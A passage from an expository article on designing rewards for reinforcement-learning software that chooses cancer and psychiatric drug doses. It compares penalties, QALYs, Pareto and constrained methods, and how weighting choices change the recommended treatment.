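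A very large penalty causes a different problem, because it fixes how much benefit justifies a given risk of death. A dose that adds a probability *p* of death must gain at least *p* times the size of the penalty elsewhere in the reward to be chosen. With a penalty of −10,000, an extra risk of one in a thousand subtracts 10 points, the same as five months of severe side effects in the example. Some patients would accept that trade-off and others would not, but few designers present the penalty to patients in these terms.

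Quality-adjusted life years avoid the need for a separate penalty. If *u*ₜ is the patient's health utility after decision *t* and Δ*t* is the time until the next decision, the reward can simply be:

$$r_t = u_t\,\Delta t$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to QALYs, and they stop when the patient dies. The method requires a utility at every decision, which few records contain.

### Wellness and tumour size in early simulations

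Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) presented an early and influential design in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*. They simulated chemotherapy and gave the software a reward with terms for survival, wellness and tumour size. This objective is broader than many later ones, but a mathematical model calculated wellness from the dose and the state of the tumour rather than from patients' ratings.

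Maass and Kim (2017), in *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities*, studied the weights themselves. Their software chose between kinds of treatment instead of doses. One was an aggressive treatment that a patient could have only once, such as radiotherapy to the whole brain. The others were a milder treatment that doctors could repeat, and no treatment for the time being. Side effects, *s*, and tumour progression, *m*, each ran from 0 to 10, where 0 was the best state and 10 meant death. After three treatment periods, the software received this reward:

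$$r = c\,(100 - s^2) + (1-c)(100 - m^2)$$

The weight on side effects is *c*. Squaring the scores makes improvements count more for sicker patients: going from 9 to 8 on either scale adds 17 points before weighting, while going from 2 to 1 adds 3. Squaring is also a value judgement, because it makes the trade-off between the two outcomes vary between patients.

The published probabilities make it possible to work out a single decision. In the last period, the aggressive treatment has a 70% chance of improving the tumour by one step and a 60% chance of worsening side effects by one step. For the milder treatment, the chances are 60% and 40%. Without treatment, side effects have a 60% chance of improving and the tumour has a 70% chance of growing. For a patient with side effects at 5 and the tumour at 7, the expected changes in reward are:

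| Weight on side effects | Aggressive treatment | Milder treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | **+3.87** | +3.73 | −5.20 |
| 1/2 | +1.25 | **+1.70** | −2.55 |
| 2/3 | −1.37 | −0.33 | **+0.10** |

*Calculated from the published probabilities and reward. Bold marks the choice in each row.*

Three plausible weights lead to three different treatments for the same patient. A small error in the probabilities could also change the choice, because the differences within a row can be small, as with the first two treatments in the top row.

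Across all the states Maass and Kim simulated, giving the tumour more weight also led to more treatment. They tested timing by adding a reward after each period. When this reward was for few side effects, the software more often recommended no treatment and saved the aggressive treatment for the last period. When it was for a smaller tumour, the software recommended the aggressive treatment more often in every period.

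Although the scales have matching ends, the sum can still rank a dead patient above a living one. With equal weights, a patient who died of side effects with a tumour score of 1 gets a reward of 49.5, while a living patient with both scores at 8 gets only 36. The good tumour score offsets the death because a plain sum allows any outcome to make up for any other. A rule that gives every death a reward of 0 would fix this.

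Maass and Kim list QALYs among several measures that could serve as a final or intermediate reward, and they suggest fitting the reward to a patient's own preferences. Their simulations use neither QALYs nor patient preferences, and the side-effect score is an abstract number from 0 to 10, not tied to a particular symptom.

### A penalty on the dose

*Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards* (Yauney and Shah, 2018) describes software trained to schedule chemotherapy for simulated patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The software received a reward when the tumour's average diameter shrank and a penalty that depended on the doses it gave. The researchers call the dose penalty "action-derived" because it depends on what the software does instead of what happens to the patient.

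MIT News' *Artificial intelligence model “learns” from patient data* (2018) reports that the researchers trained the software on 50 simulated patients, with about 20,000 trial runs for each, and tested it on 50 more. Without a dose penalty, the software designed nearly the same schedules as human experts. With a penalty, it cut nearly all doses to a quarter or a half and often gave treatment twice a year instead of monthly. Tumours reportedly shrank about as much as before.

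If a quarter of the dose shrinks a simulated tumour as much as the full dose, the rest of the drug adds very little, and even a small penalty would remove it. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the tumour model is accurate at low doses, which cannot be tested on simulated patients. The chemotherapy controllers of Kidane and colleagues also had a dose penalty, but they still gave more than 90% of the maximum. Depending on its weight and on how the simulated tumour responds, a dose penalty can remove most of the drug or hardly any of it.

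MIT News presented the work as a way to improve patients' quality of life. Pratik Shah, who supervised it, spoke of "the quality of life — the dosing toxicity", as though they were the same thing. The paper more cautiously describes the dose-based rewards as "partial proxies for outcomes". The experiment shows that software gives less of a drug when it loses points for giving it. Lower doses may well make patients feel better, but the simulation did not measure how patients felt.

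### Scoring a side effect by its grade

Maier, Hartung and colleagues replaced the dose with a side effect that doctors can measure. In *Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology* (2020), they simulated lung cancer patients on paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug that lowers the number of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection. Doctors grade this shortage, called neutropenia, from 0 for none to 4 for life-threatening. The software chose a dose for each of six three-week cycles and received this reward:

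$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{grade 0} \\ +1 & \text{grades 1, 2 and 3} \\ -2 & \text{grade 4} \end{cases}$$

The reward includes a penalty when a patient has no neutropenia. In earlier studies, patients who developed some neutropenia tended to live longer, perhaps because it showed that the drug was reaching its target. One blood count therefore serves as a proxy for both safety and benefit, and it gives the software a signal about survival within weeks. Varying the discount factor made little difference.

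To test the weights, Maier and colleagues changed the penalty for grade 4 from −1 to −2 and then to −3. As the penalty grew, fewer simulated patients had grade 4 neutropenia and more had grade 0. Lower doses would produce this pattern. The researchers advise settling the goal of treatment before writing the reward, and also comparing several versions of the reward.

A little algebra shows what the three penalties mean. If the penalty for grade 4 is *k*, and *P*₀ and *P*₄ are the chances of grades 0 and 4, the expected reward for a cycle is:

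$$1 - 2P_0 - (1+k)P_4$$

Raising *k* from 1 to 2 does not double the importance of grade 4, because a patient who reaches grade 4 also misses the +1 for a good result. In the following example, the lower dose leaves 30% of patients at grade 0 and 5% at grade 4, while the higher dose leaves 20% at grade 0 and 12% at grade 4.

| Penalty for grade 4 | Grade 0 cases as bad as one grade 4 case | Lower dose | Higher dose |
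|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.30 | **0.36** |
| −2 | 1.5 | **0.25** | 0.24 |
| −3 | 2 | **0.20** | 0.12 |

*The chances are invented. Bold marks the dose with the higher expected reward.*

Such weights are easy to misread. For a related method in the same paper, the researchers minimised the chances of grades 4 and 0 with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. This makes a grade 4 case twice as bad as a grade 0 case, which corresponds to a penalty of −3 rather than −2 in the reward above, though the researchers described the two as similar. They suggest that the difference in weighting may explain why the two methods gave slightly different results.

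Another comparison in the paper better shows how much an objective can matter. Maier and colleagues ran one conventional dosing method with two objectives. One was a graded score that penalised very low neutrophil counts more heavily than high ones. The other was the squared distance from a target of 1 billion cells per litre. In the first cycle, 10.5% of simulated patients reached grade 4 with the graded score and 22% with the target. By the sixth cycle, the figures were 23.5% and 41.5%.

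The squared distance, a natural choice for an engineer, penalizes errors in both directions equally. A count of 0.4 billion is life-threatening and a count of 1.6 billion is not, but both are 0.6 billion from the target and receive the same penalty of 0.36.

A low neutrophil count can lead to dangerous infections, but patients can't feel the count itself. Paclitaxel also causes numbness and pain in the hands and feet, which could get much worse while the software continued to earn +1 every cycle. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that dosing decisions should ideally account for nerve damage, the tumour's response and survival, and say their method could be extended to patient-reported outcomes.

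### Points from colon cancer records

A master's thesis by Shiranthika (2021), *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, tried to include more of what happens to a patient. It used hospital records of 40 people with advanced colon cancer, who received 576 drug combinations between them. The software recommended doses of six drugs for each two-week cycle. Its reward was the sum of five terms:

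| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Tumour size | +6 if gone, +2 if smaller, −6 if larger |
| Body weight | +1 if higher, −1 if lower |
| Side-effect index | +2 if lower, −2 if higher |
| Response to the drugs | +120 if complete, +60 if partial, +30 if stable, −60 if the cancer progressed |
| Death | −200 |

The five terms in the formula affect the reward by very different amounts. Side effects can change it by at most 4 points in one cycle, from −2 to +2, while the smallest step between two levels of response is 30 points. Raising the chance of a partial response instead of stable disease by 14 percentage points adds 4.2 points to the expected reward, more than the largest possible improvement in side effects. For most decisions, the software will therefore act almost as though side effects were not in the reward.

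The side-effect term also discards most of the information that went into it. The hospital's index adds up points for nine side effects according to their grade. The most severe fatigue adds 2 points, the most severe vomiting adds 8, and the most severe neutropenia with fever adds 24. These values reflect a judgement about how much each side effect matters, since the worst fatigue counts the same as the mildest vomiting. But the reward uses only the direction of the change, so it falls by 2 points whether a patient loses some hair or develops a life-threatening infection.

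Because the term rewards change, it penalizes lasting harm very little. Suppose a patient is exhausted from the second cycle until the sixth. The software loses 2 points in the second cycle and nothing afterwards. If the exhaustion lifts at the end, the software gets the 2 points back, so the total penalty for months of exhaustion is zero, apart from any discounting. A penalty on the level of the index in each cycle would avoid this.

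Tumour size counts twice in the reward, once directly and again through the response, which doctors judge largely from changes in size. Scans took place only about every six cycles, so Shiranthika interpolated the tumour sizes between them. Many of the tumour rewards the software learned from are therefore estimates.

The penalty for death has the weakness described earlier. Four cycles with a progressing cancer lose 240 points before discounting, compared with 200 for dying, so living through those eight weeks can score worse than immediate death, whatever the patient thinks of them. Doctors usually change the treatment when a cancer progresses, so long runs of this kind may be rare in the records, but the comparison could still affect a learned policy.

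The records did include each patient's performance status, a doctor's rough rating at each cycle of how active the patient was and how much care they needed. Shiranthika included this rating in the state, so it could influence the recommended dose, but not in the reward. Using the rating in the reward would have been a simple way to bring the objective closer to quality of life, although it would still be the doctor's view and not the patient's.

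### Givinostat and three blood counts

Givinostat is an experimental drug for polycythaemia vera, a chronic blood cancer in which the bone marrow makes too many blood cells. Doctors try to bring platelets, white blood cells and haematocrit (the share of the blood that is red cells) into range. Too much of the drug pushes platelets and white cells too low. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies* (De Carlo, Tosca and Magni, 2025) used Q-learning to choose doses between 50 and 200 mg a day for virtual patients, usually in 28-day cycles.

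Their original reward was 0 if platelets or white cells fell to a severely low level. Otherwise, it was the sum of three terms, one for each measurement:

$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(10\,L_j + 7\,D_j + 5\,T_j\right)$$

*L* is the score for the level at the end of the cycle, *D* is the share of days in the target range, and *T* is the score for the trend. Each runs from 0 to 1, so the maximum reward per cycle is 66. The level gets the largest weight because doctors adjust the dose according to the blood test at the end of the cycle. That is a sensible way to match clinical practice, but the last day does not necessarily matter more to the patient than the other 27.

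A reward of 0 was the heaviest penalty here, because every other result received a positive reward. De Carlo and colleagues first trained one dosing rule for all patients. This reward led it to favour low doses, which rarely caused severe toxicity but often failed to control the disease. This was probably because a single rule had no way to identify in advance which patients were sensitive to the drug, so protecting them required lower doses for everyone.

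The researchers then removed the zero and let the score fall gradually as the counts became too low. Response rates rose, but so did toxicity. In the revised formula, a severely low platelet count of just under 75 billion per litre earns about 0.16 for its level, the same as a count of about 510 billion, which is only moderately above the target range of 150 to 400 billion. The software now lost much less reward for letting counts fall too low, which is more dangerous than letting them rise too high.

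De Carlo and colleagues tested the revised rule on ten groups of 98 virtual patients against the protocol planned for a clinical trial. They also trained a separate rule for each patient in the original training group, using the original reward with the zero.

| Virtual patients | Dosing rule | Complete response after 8 months | At least one severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten test groups | One learned rule, revised reward | 77% | 40% |
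| Ten test groups | Clinical protocol | 83% | 14% |
| Training group | One learned rule, revised reward | 75% | 44% |
| Training group | Separate rules, original reward | 93% | 0% |
| Training group | Clinical protocol | 79% | 12% |

A complete response means all three measurements are in range. The single learned rule did slightly worse than the protocol on response and much worse on safety. It started patients on 150 or 200 mg a day, while the protocol started them on 100 mg, and most of the severe toxicity came early in treatment. The paper's abstract reports the similar response rates but not the difference in toxicity, which is arguably the more important result.

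The separate rules look far better, and they brought patients to a stable response in a median of 47 days, compared with 105 under the protocol. But the researchers assumed that each virtual patient's exact response was known before the first dose, which no doctor can know, and they left random variation out of the simulation. The software could therefore pick the right starting dose at once, with no need for caution. The 93% figure is best read as an upper limit on what personalised dosing could achieve with this reward. De Carlo and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and call for randomised trials.

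In a further experiment, the researchers added a bonus for being in complete response at eight months, when the planned trial would measure response. Every virtual patient then responded at eight months, which shows how closely the software follows its reward. The bonus would help a company whose trial depends on that measurement, but a patient has no particular reason to prefer good blood counts in month eight over good counts in month five.

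All the objectives in these rewards are laboratory values, which are reasonable choices because the disease can cause blood clots and the drug can cause bleeding and infection. But people with polycythaemia vera often have itching and fatigue as well, and the rewards include neither. "Multiobjective" means only that a design contains several quantities, and here they all come from the same blood sample.

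### Where quality of life appears

None of the six designs rewards the software for how patients rate their own quality of life. Four include a proxy for it in the reward, and the other two base the reward only on blood counts.

| Design | What the reward contains | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng | Survival, simulated wellness, tumour size | Proxy: wellness calculated by a model |
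| Maass and Kim | Side effects, tumour progression | Proxy: an abstract side-effect score, which QALYs could replace |
| Yauney and Shah | Tumour size, dose | Proxy: the dose |
| Maier and colleagues | Grade of neutropenia | Neither |
| Shiranthika | Tumour, body weight, side effects, response, death | Proxy: side effects graded by clinicians, with very little weight |
| De Carlo and colleagues | Platelets, white blood cells, haematocrit | Neither |

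Including a proxy for wellbeing does not make a design safer or more useful. The neutropenia reward has no term for wellbeing, but its designers tested its weights openly and a doctor can see what it does. The colon cancer reward has terms for far more of the patient's experience, but its weights give side effects almost no influence.

Simulation explains part of the gap, since a virtual patient cannot fill in a questionnaire. Developers could simulate the answers. For instance, the reanalysis by Xia and colleagues estimated how the odds of patients reporting frequent diarrhoea rise with exposure to a drug. A simulator could use a similar curve to generate a symptom score for each dose, and the reward could include that score with a weight that patients helped to set.

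## Keeping the objectives separate

All of those rewards fix the weights before training, so a patient who disagrees with them needs a differently trained program. A designer can instead keep survival, symptoms and side effects as separate numbers during training and leave the weighing until someone has to choose a dose. The program then offers several good options rather than a single best one.

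### Vector rewards and Pareto-optimality

With this approach, the reward after each decision is a vector, which is a list with one number for each objective. The software adds up each number separately, so the value of a policy π is also a list:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\mathbf{r}_t\right] = (V_1, V_2, \dots, V_D)$$

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends vector rewards for software with ethical goals because they keep the trade-offs explicit, whereas a single total does not show which objective was sacrificed.

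Suppose the three-dose example gains a fourth option, a step-down schedule that starts high and later drops.

| Option | Survival | Health utility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 months | 0.80 |
| Step-down | 21 months | 0.73 |
| Middle | 23 months | 0.72 |
| High | 24 months | 0.55 |

*All figures are invented.*

All four options are Pareto-optimal, because each step down the table adds survival and lowers utility. A weighted sum gives each option a score of survival + *w* × utility, where *w* is the number of months of life that one full point of utility is worth. For the step-down schedule to win, it has to beat both of its neighbours:

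$$21 + 0.73w > 20 + 0.80w \;\Rightarrow\; w < 14.3$$

$$21 + 0.73w > 23 + 0.72w \;\Rightarrow\; w > 200$$

No weight satisfies both conditions, so none selects the step-down schedule. The high dose scores highest when *w* is below 5.9, the middle dose between 5.9 and 37.5, and the low dose above that. Ranking by quality-adjusted survival doesn't select the schedule either, because it gets only 21 × 0.73 = 15.3 months. Requiring a utility of at least 0.73 and then choosing the longest survival does select it, because only the low dose and the schedule meet the requirement, and the schedule gives one more month.

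On a graph of survival against utility, the step-down schedule lies below the straight line joining the low and middle doses. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) explains that trying every possible weight finds only points on the outer edge of such a graph, the convex hull, and misses any that lie in a dent.

The dent disappears if a hospital can choose doses by lottery. Giving a random third of patients the middle dose and the rest the low dose would produce an average of 21 months at a utility of 0.77, which beats the step-down schedule. Lotteries make the set convex by filling in all the points between the original options. In a convex set, every Pareto-optimal point is best under some weights, as *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) states. A lottery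 is little help to an individual patient, who gets the result of one dose or the other, not the average.

Someone might have a good reason to prefer the step-down schedule, for example if they could keep working at a utility of 0.73 but not at 0.72. Without such a reason, most people would probably give up 0.01 of utility for two more months. A weighted sum can therefore miss a reasonable option, but not every option it misses is worth having.

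### Schizophrenia drugs under every weighting

The ranges of *w* in the example are more informative than a single recommendation, because they show what a person would have to believe for each dose to be right. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, worked out how to compute such ranges for a series of treatment decisions. They combined two objectives with a weight δ between 0 and 1:

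$$r = (1-\delta)\,r_0 + \delta\,r_1$$

At the last decision, the score of each treatment is a straight line in δ. Their worked example has four treatments:

| Treatment | First objective | Second objective | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

The first boundary is where the lines for A and B cross, at 0.8 − 0.6δ = 0.5 + 0.1δ. D is never the best option because B is better on both objectives. The software only has to find the crossings, so it can cover every possible weight without retraining for each one.

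Earlier decisions are harder because their value depends on the best later treatment, which changes with δ. Plotted against δ, the value is a series of straight segments, and the software tracks the points where they meet. The number of these points can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, so the exact method suits a treatment with a few stages better than one with hundreds. It also assumes that the weights a patient gives the objectives stay the same throughout.

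*Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) extended the method to three objectives and applied it to the schizophrenia trial that Butler and colleagues also used. According to *Impaired insight in schizophrenia*, the trial ran at 57 American centres from 2001 to 2004. Most patients started on one of five drugs, chosen at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Patients who stopped the first drug could switch to a second, chosen at random from a list that depended on whether the first had failed to control symptoms or caused intolerable side effects.

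The three objectives were psychotic symptoms, body mass index and quality of life at the end of a patient's time in the trial. Lizotte and colleagues converted each one to a percentile of the scores patients had at the start, with higher always better. With only symptoms and weight in the calculation, the results were:

| Decision | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only weight counts | Never best |
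|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| Second drug, after poor symptom control | Clozapine | Any of olanzapine, risperidone and quetiapine (treated as one option) | Neither option |
| Second drug, after side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone for milder symptoms | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |

In what Lizotte and colleagues call "inverse preference elicitation", the software shows the range of weights for which each drug is best, instead of asking for a patient's weights and returning one drug. If a patient's preferences lie near the boundary between two ranges, the two drugs are about equally good for that patient, and the choice can depend on price or the number of tablets a day.

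Adding quality of life had surprisingly little effect on the choice of a second drug. Once a patient had decided how much weight gain mattered, the best drug to try after stopping the first because of side effects was usually the same, whatever relative importance they gave to symptoms and quality of life. Lizotte and colleagues suggest that controlling symptoms also improves quality of life. Another reason may be that the measures overlap. Trained interviewers score quality of life on the Heinrichs-Carpenter scale, which psychiatrists designed to capture problems such as lost motivation and social withdrawal, and symptom scales include some of the same problems. Asking patients directly about sedation or restlessness might have shown larger differences between the drugs.

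Quality of life had more effect on the choice of the first drug. Ziprasidone was best over a wider range of weights as symptoms became less important. Every drug was now best for some combination of symptom severity and preferences, including the two that had never been best before.

The ranges depend on units, just as the weights in a single reward do. When Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the weight-gain score by 50, the same drugs appeared in the same order, but two of the three ranges became very narrow and sat near δ = 0. A program that tested only a grid of weights could have missed risperidone.

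The analysis also gives no margin of error for the boundaries and does not correct for missing data. Keeping objectives separate helps only with the objectives a designer includes, and this analysis omits the toxicity that makes clozapine a last resort. The wide range of weights that favour clozapine therefore does not account for that danger.

The trial compared drugs, but the same method would work for doses, with 50, 100 and 150 mg as the options instead of olanzapine and ziprasidone. With many closely spaced doses, each would be best over only a tiny range of weights, so a designer would probably group them.

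### Discarding only clearly inferior treatments

To use those ranges, a patient still needs a rough idea of how much weight gain a given improvement in symptoms is worth. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, which appeared in its final form in 2014, ask an easier question. For each outcome on its own, a clinician states the smallest difference that would justify changing treatment. Call these differences Δ*Y* and Δ*Z*, and let *r_Y* and *r_Z* be the expected advantages of treatment A over treatment B on the two outcomes. The software recommends A alone if:

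$$r_Y \ge \Delta_Y \text{ and } r_Z > -\Delta_Z, \quad \text{or} \quad r_Z \ge \Delta_Z \text{ and } r_Y > -\Delta_Y$$

The software recommends A alone only if A is meaningfully better than B on one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. The same test applies to B. If neither passes, the software recommends both and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient.

Laber and colleagues tried this on data from the same schizophrenia trial, with a threshold of five percentile points for both symptoms and weight. Among 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, they compared olanzapine with the other three drugs combined. For a typical patient, olanzapine was about 6.5 points better on symptoms and 8 points worse on weight, so the software returned both options for everyone. Among 56 patients whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms, it recommended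 clozapine alone for most. It kept both options for the slimmest quarter, because clozapine was likely to worsen their weight by a meaningful amount.

The software treats these estimates as exact, but the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 13 points for olanzapine's advantage on symptoms. If the true advantage were 4 points, the rule would drop olanzapine for a typical patient, because the drug would be meaningfully worse on weight without being meaningfully better on symptoms.

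In a second example, from a depression trial, Laber and colleagues compared the drug nefazodone alone with nefazodone plus talking therapy in 336 patients. The outcomes were the change in depression and physical functioning, which patients reported on a standard questionnaire. A simplified version of the rule always kept the combination on the list, and also kept the drug alone for patients who slept poorly and had trouble with everyday physical roles. The objectives hardly conflicted in this trial, so separating them changed little.

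Another simulation used patients for whom the two outcomes often favoured different treatments. A weighted sum with slightly wrong weights could do nearly as badly as always picking the worse treatment on the list. Choosing from the list gave steadier results for all preferences, but this result assumed that doctors would pick the right treatment 75% of the time. That assumption is plausible but untested.

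When treatment involves several decisions, the best first treatment depends on what doctors choose later. The software therefore goes through the possible rules for making those later choices (there were 61,659 in the schizophrenia data) and keeps any first treatment that is justified under at least one of them.

*Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) extended the method to any number of treatments and decisions, and to patients whose preferences change over time. Under its rule of *practical domination*, one option eliminates another if it is meaningfully better on some objective and not meaningfully worse on any. In the dosing example, suppose that 1.5 months and 0.02 of utility are the smallest differences that matter. The middle dose then eliminates the step-down schedule, which is two months shorter and only 0.01 better.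 It also eliminates the high dose, whose one-month advantage is too small to matter. This leaves the patient to choose between the low and middle doses.

This rule has an odd flaw, which Lizotte and Laber illustrate with three treatments and a threshold of 0.5 on both objectives:

| Treatment | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| B | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| C | 1.8 | 5.6 |

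Treatment A eliminates B, and B eliminates C, but A does not eliminate C because C is 0.7 better than A on the second objective. If A and C are the only treatments, both stay on the list. Adding B removes C, even though A eliminates B.

The proposed solution is a stricter test called strong practical domination. It removes an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and meaningfully better on at least one. Options that fail only the looser test, such as the step-down schedule, stay on the list with a warning.

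Lizotte and Laber compared several rules for the first drug in the schizophrenia trial, using symptoms and weight but not quality of life:

| Which drugs stay on the list | Average number, out of five | Patient states with at least one drug removed |
|---|---|---|
| Those that are best under some fixed weights | 2.26 | 100% |
| Those that are Pareto-optimal for some later choice of treatment | 4.14 | 68% |
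| Those that pass the strong test and have no warning | 4.30 | 55% |
| Those that pass the strong test whatever treatment follows | 2.56 | 100% |

The researchers argue that when two rules are both acceptable, the one that leaves more choice is better. But a list averaging 4.3 of the five drugs gives a doctor little guidance. The last rule seems more useful for a busy clinic, because it removes about half the drugs and the rest are still reasonable if the patient's preferences change.

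### Hard limits and priority orders

A designer can also state what is unacceptable and let the software maximise something else within that limit. Computer scientists call this a constrained decision process:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

The reward *r*ₜ might be tumour control, *c*ₜ might be 1 for each severe side effect and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the highest acceptable total of *c*ₜ. Doctors already think this way, since the maximum tolerated dose is set by a limit on side effects.

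A single limit for the whole treatment lets the software concentrate the risk in one stage. If the limit were 0.10 severe episodes of low blood sugar over four stages of diabetes treatment, for example, the software could accept 0.08 in the first stage alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* by setting a limit at each stage. They developed the method with type 2 diabetes in mind, where stronger treatment tends to bring both more benefit and more acute harm.

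A more basic problem is that the formula limits an average. Suppose the software has to maximise survival while keeping average utility at 0.73 or more, and it may choose doses at random. Its best policy is to give seven patients in eight the middle dose and one in eight the low dose:

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.72 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 0.80 = 0.73, \qquad \tfrac{7}{8}\times 23 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 20 = 22.6 \text{ months}$$

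The policy meets the limit exactly, yet seven in eight patients get a dose that falls short of it. To protect each patient, a designer has to apply the limit to patients individually, for example by capping the share whose utility drops below 0.73. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* points out that applying the limit to each patient makes a difference only for objectives that are not weighted sums, which include any objective with a threshold.

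A small change in a limit can also switch the choice of treatment. With the limit at 0.73, the rule from the start of the example selects the step-down schedule. Raising the limit to 0.74 switches the choice to the low dose, and lowering it to 0.72 switches it to the middle dose and adds two months of life. A limit is easier to discuss than a weight, but no gain in survival can make up for even a small shortfall, and any surplus above the limit counts for nothing.

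In a strict priority order, the software compares options on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. Exact ties are rare when the scores are decimals, so the lower objectives rarely matter. With survival first, the software chooses the high dose because its survival is a month longer, and ignores utility. A common remedy is to allow some slack. If every option within two months of the longest survival counts as tied, only the middle and high doses remain, and the software chooses the middle dose for its higher utility. The size of the slack then limits how much survival can be traded for utility, much as a weight would.

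### A weight large enough to guarantee a priority

For standard RL software, it would be convenient if a weighted sum could enforce a priority order. Under some conditions it can. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) presents the result, building on work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021), who called the technique *ethical embedding*. The software maximises:

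$$V_x + w\,V_N$$

Here *V_x* is the value of the ordinary goal and *V_N* measures compliance with an ethical objective. If at least one ethical policy exists, then for some finite weight *w*, every policy that is optimal for the weighted sum is ethical and does as well on the ordinary goal as any ethical policy can.

If there are only finitely many policies, every unethical one falls short on the ethical objective by at least some positive amount, *g*. Breaking the rules can add at most a finite amount, *G*, to the ordinary goal. If the ethical objective has a weight above *G*/*g*, the weighted ethical loss from any violation is greater than the gain on the ordinary goal.

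In the dosing example, the choice of ethical objective changes which schedule is selected. If the objective is to maximize utility, any *w* above 37.5 selects the low dose, even though the other schedules offer more survival. If the objective is instead to avoid a penalty of 1 for letting utility fall below 0.73, the scores are 20 for the low dose, 21 for step-down, 23 − *w* for middle and 24 − *w* for high, so any *w* above 3 selects step-down. A weighted sum can therefore select the step-down schedule after all, once the designer makes the threshold a separate objective.

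These conditions are hard to meet in medicine. If the ethical rule is never to cause a severe side effect, no useful dose of chemotherapy is certain to comply. If the rule is to cause as few as possible, the best policy may be to give no drug. The proof also relies on a finite number of options. When the dose can take any value, the smallest shortfall may be close to zero, and a finite weight may not be enough. Finally, the proof assumes exact values, but software that learns from patient records has only estimates.

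Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the technique in a small grid world, where an agent heading for a destination finds rubbish in its way and can either take it to a bin or push it aside. The test shows that the method can work when designers know every state and consequence, but it is weak evidence for dosing. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, argues that researchers should now accept that such techniques can produce much ethical behaviour, and concentrate on how to represent ethics in the objectives and limits. For dosing, this means deciding which harms a limit should cover and how severe they must be.

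### Comparing outcomes instead of scoring them

Death is the hardest outcome to put on a numerical scale. The 2009 chemotherapy simulation by Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng subtracted 60 points for it, but there is no medical reason to choose 60 over 50 or 500. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) used a version of the same simulation without a number for death. The software learns from comparisons between whole courses of treatment instead.

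The software ranks a course of treatment in which the patient survives above one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives in both, it ranks one above the other only if that course has lower peak toxicity and a smaller tumour at the end. Otherwise, it leaves the two unranked. To choose a dose, it repeatedly simulates what would follow each possible dose and learns which one tends to lead to the higher-ranked course.

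This removes an arbitrary number, and doctors and patients often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score them. But counting wins introduces its own trade-off. In an invented example, drug A kills 3% of patients and drug B kills 1%, but survivors on A always have slightly less toxicity and a slightly smaller tumour. If we compare a random patient on A with a random patient on B, A wins whenever its patient survives, which is 97% of the time. B wins only when its patient survives and A's dies, which is about 3% of the time. The software would rank A far above B, although A triples deaths in exchange for a benefit that survivors might barely notice.

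A numerical penalty for death would at least have exposed that exchange rate to criticism. Comparisons are safer when people judge risks as well as outcomes, for example by choosing between "3% risk of death with mild nausea" and "1% risk with moderate nausea". The task then resembles a discrete choice experiment and requires the same work of surveying people.

### Changing the weights after training

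If a patient's priorities change, the software should not need weeks of retraining. In an early solution described by Lizotte and colleagues, Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) stored policies for different sets of weights, so that the collection would eventually include a good policy for almost any preference.

Later methods train one neural network for all weights. The network receives the weights *w* along with the patient's state *s* and estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*, *w*) for each dose *a*. During training, the program draws many weights at random and learns from the same experience under each. Afterwards, a clinician can enter new weights and get a new recommendation immediately. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) developed a well-known version in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* and tested it on games and a dialogue system.

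This would suit dosing because a patient could put more weight on energy before a family wedding and more on tumour control afterwards. With plain weighted sums, though, the network still cannot find an option like the step-down schedule. Its accuracy may also vary with the weights, so a network that performs well on average could recommend poor doses for someone with unusual priorities, who is most likely to need the feature. Developers would therefore have to test its recommended doses at extreme weights as well as typical ones.

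### The cost of more choice

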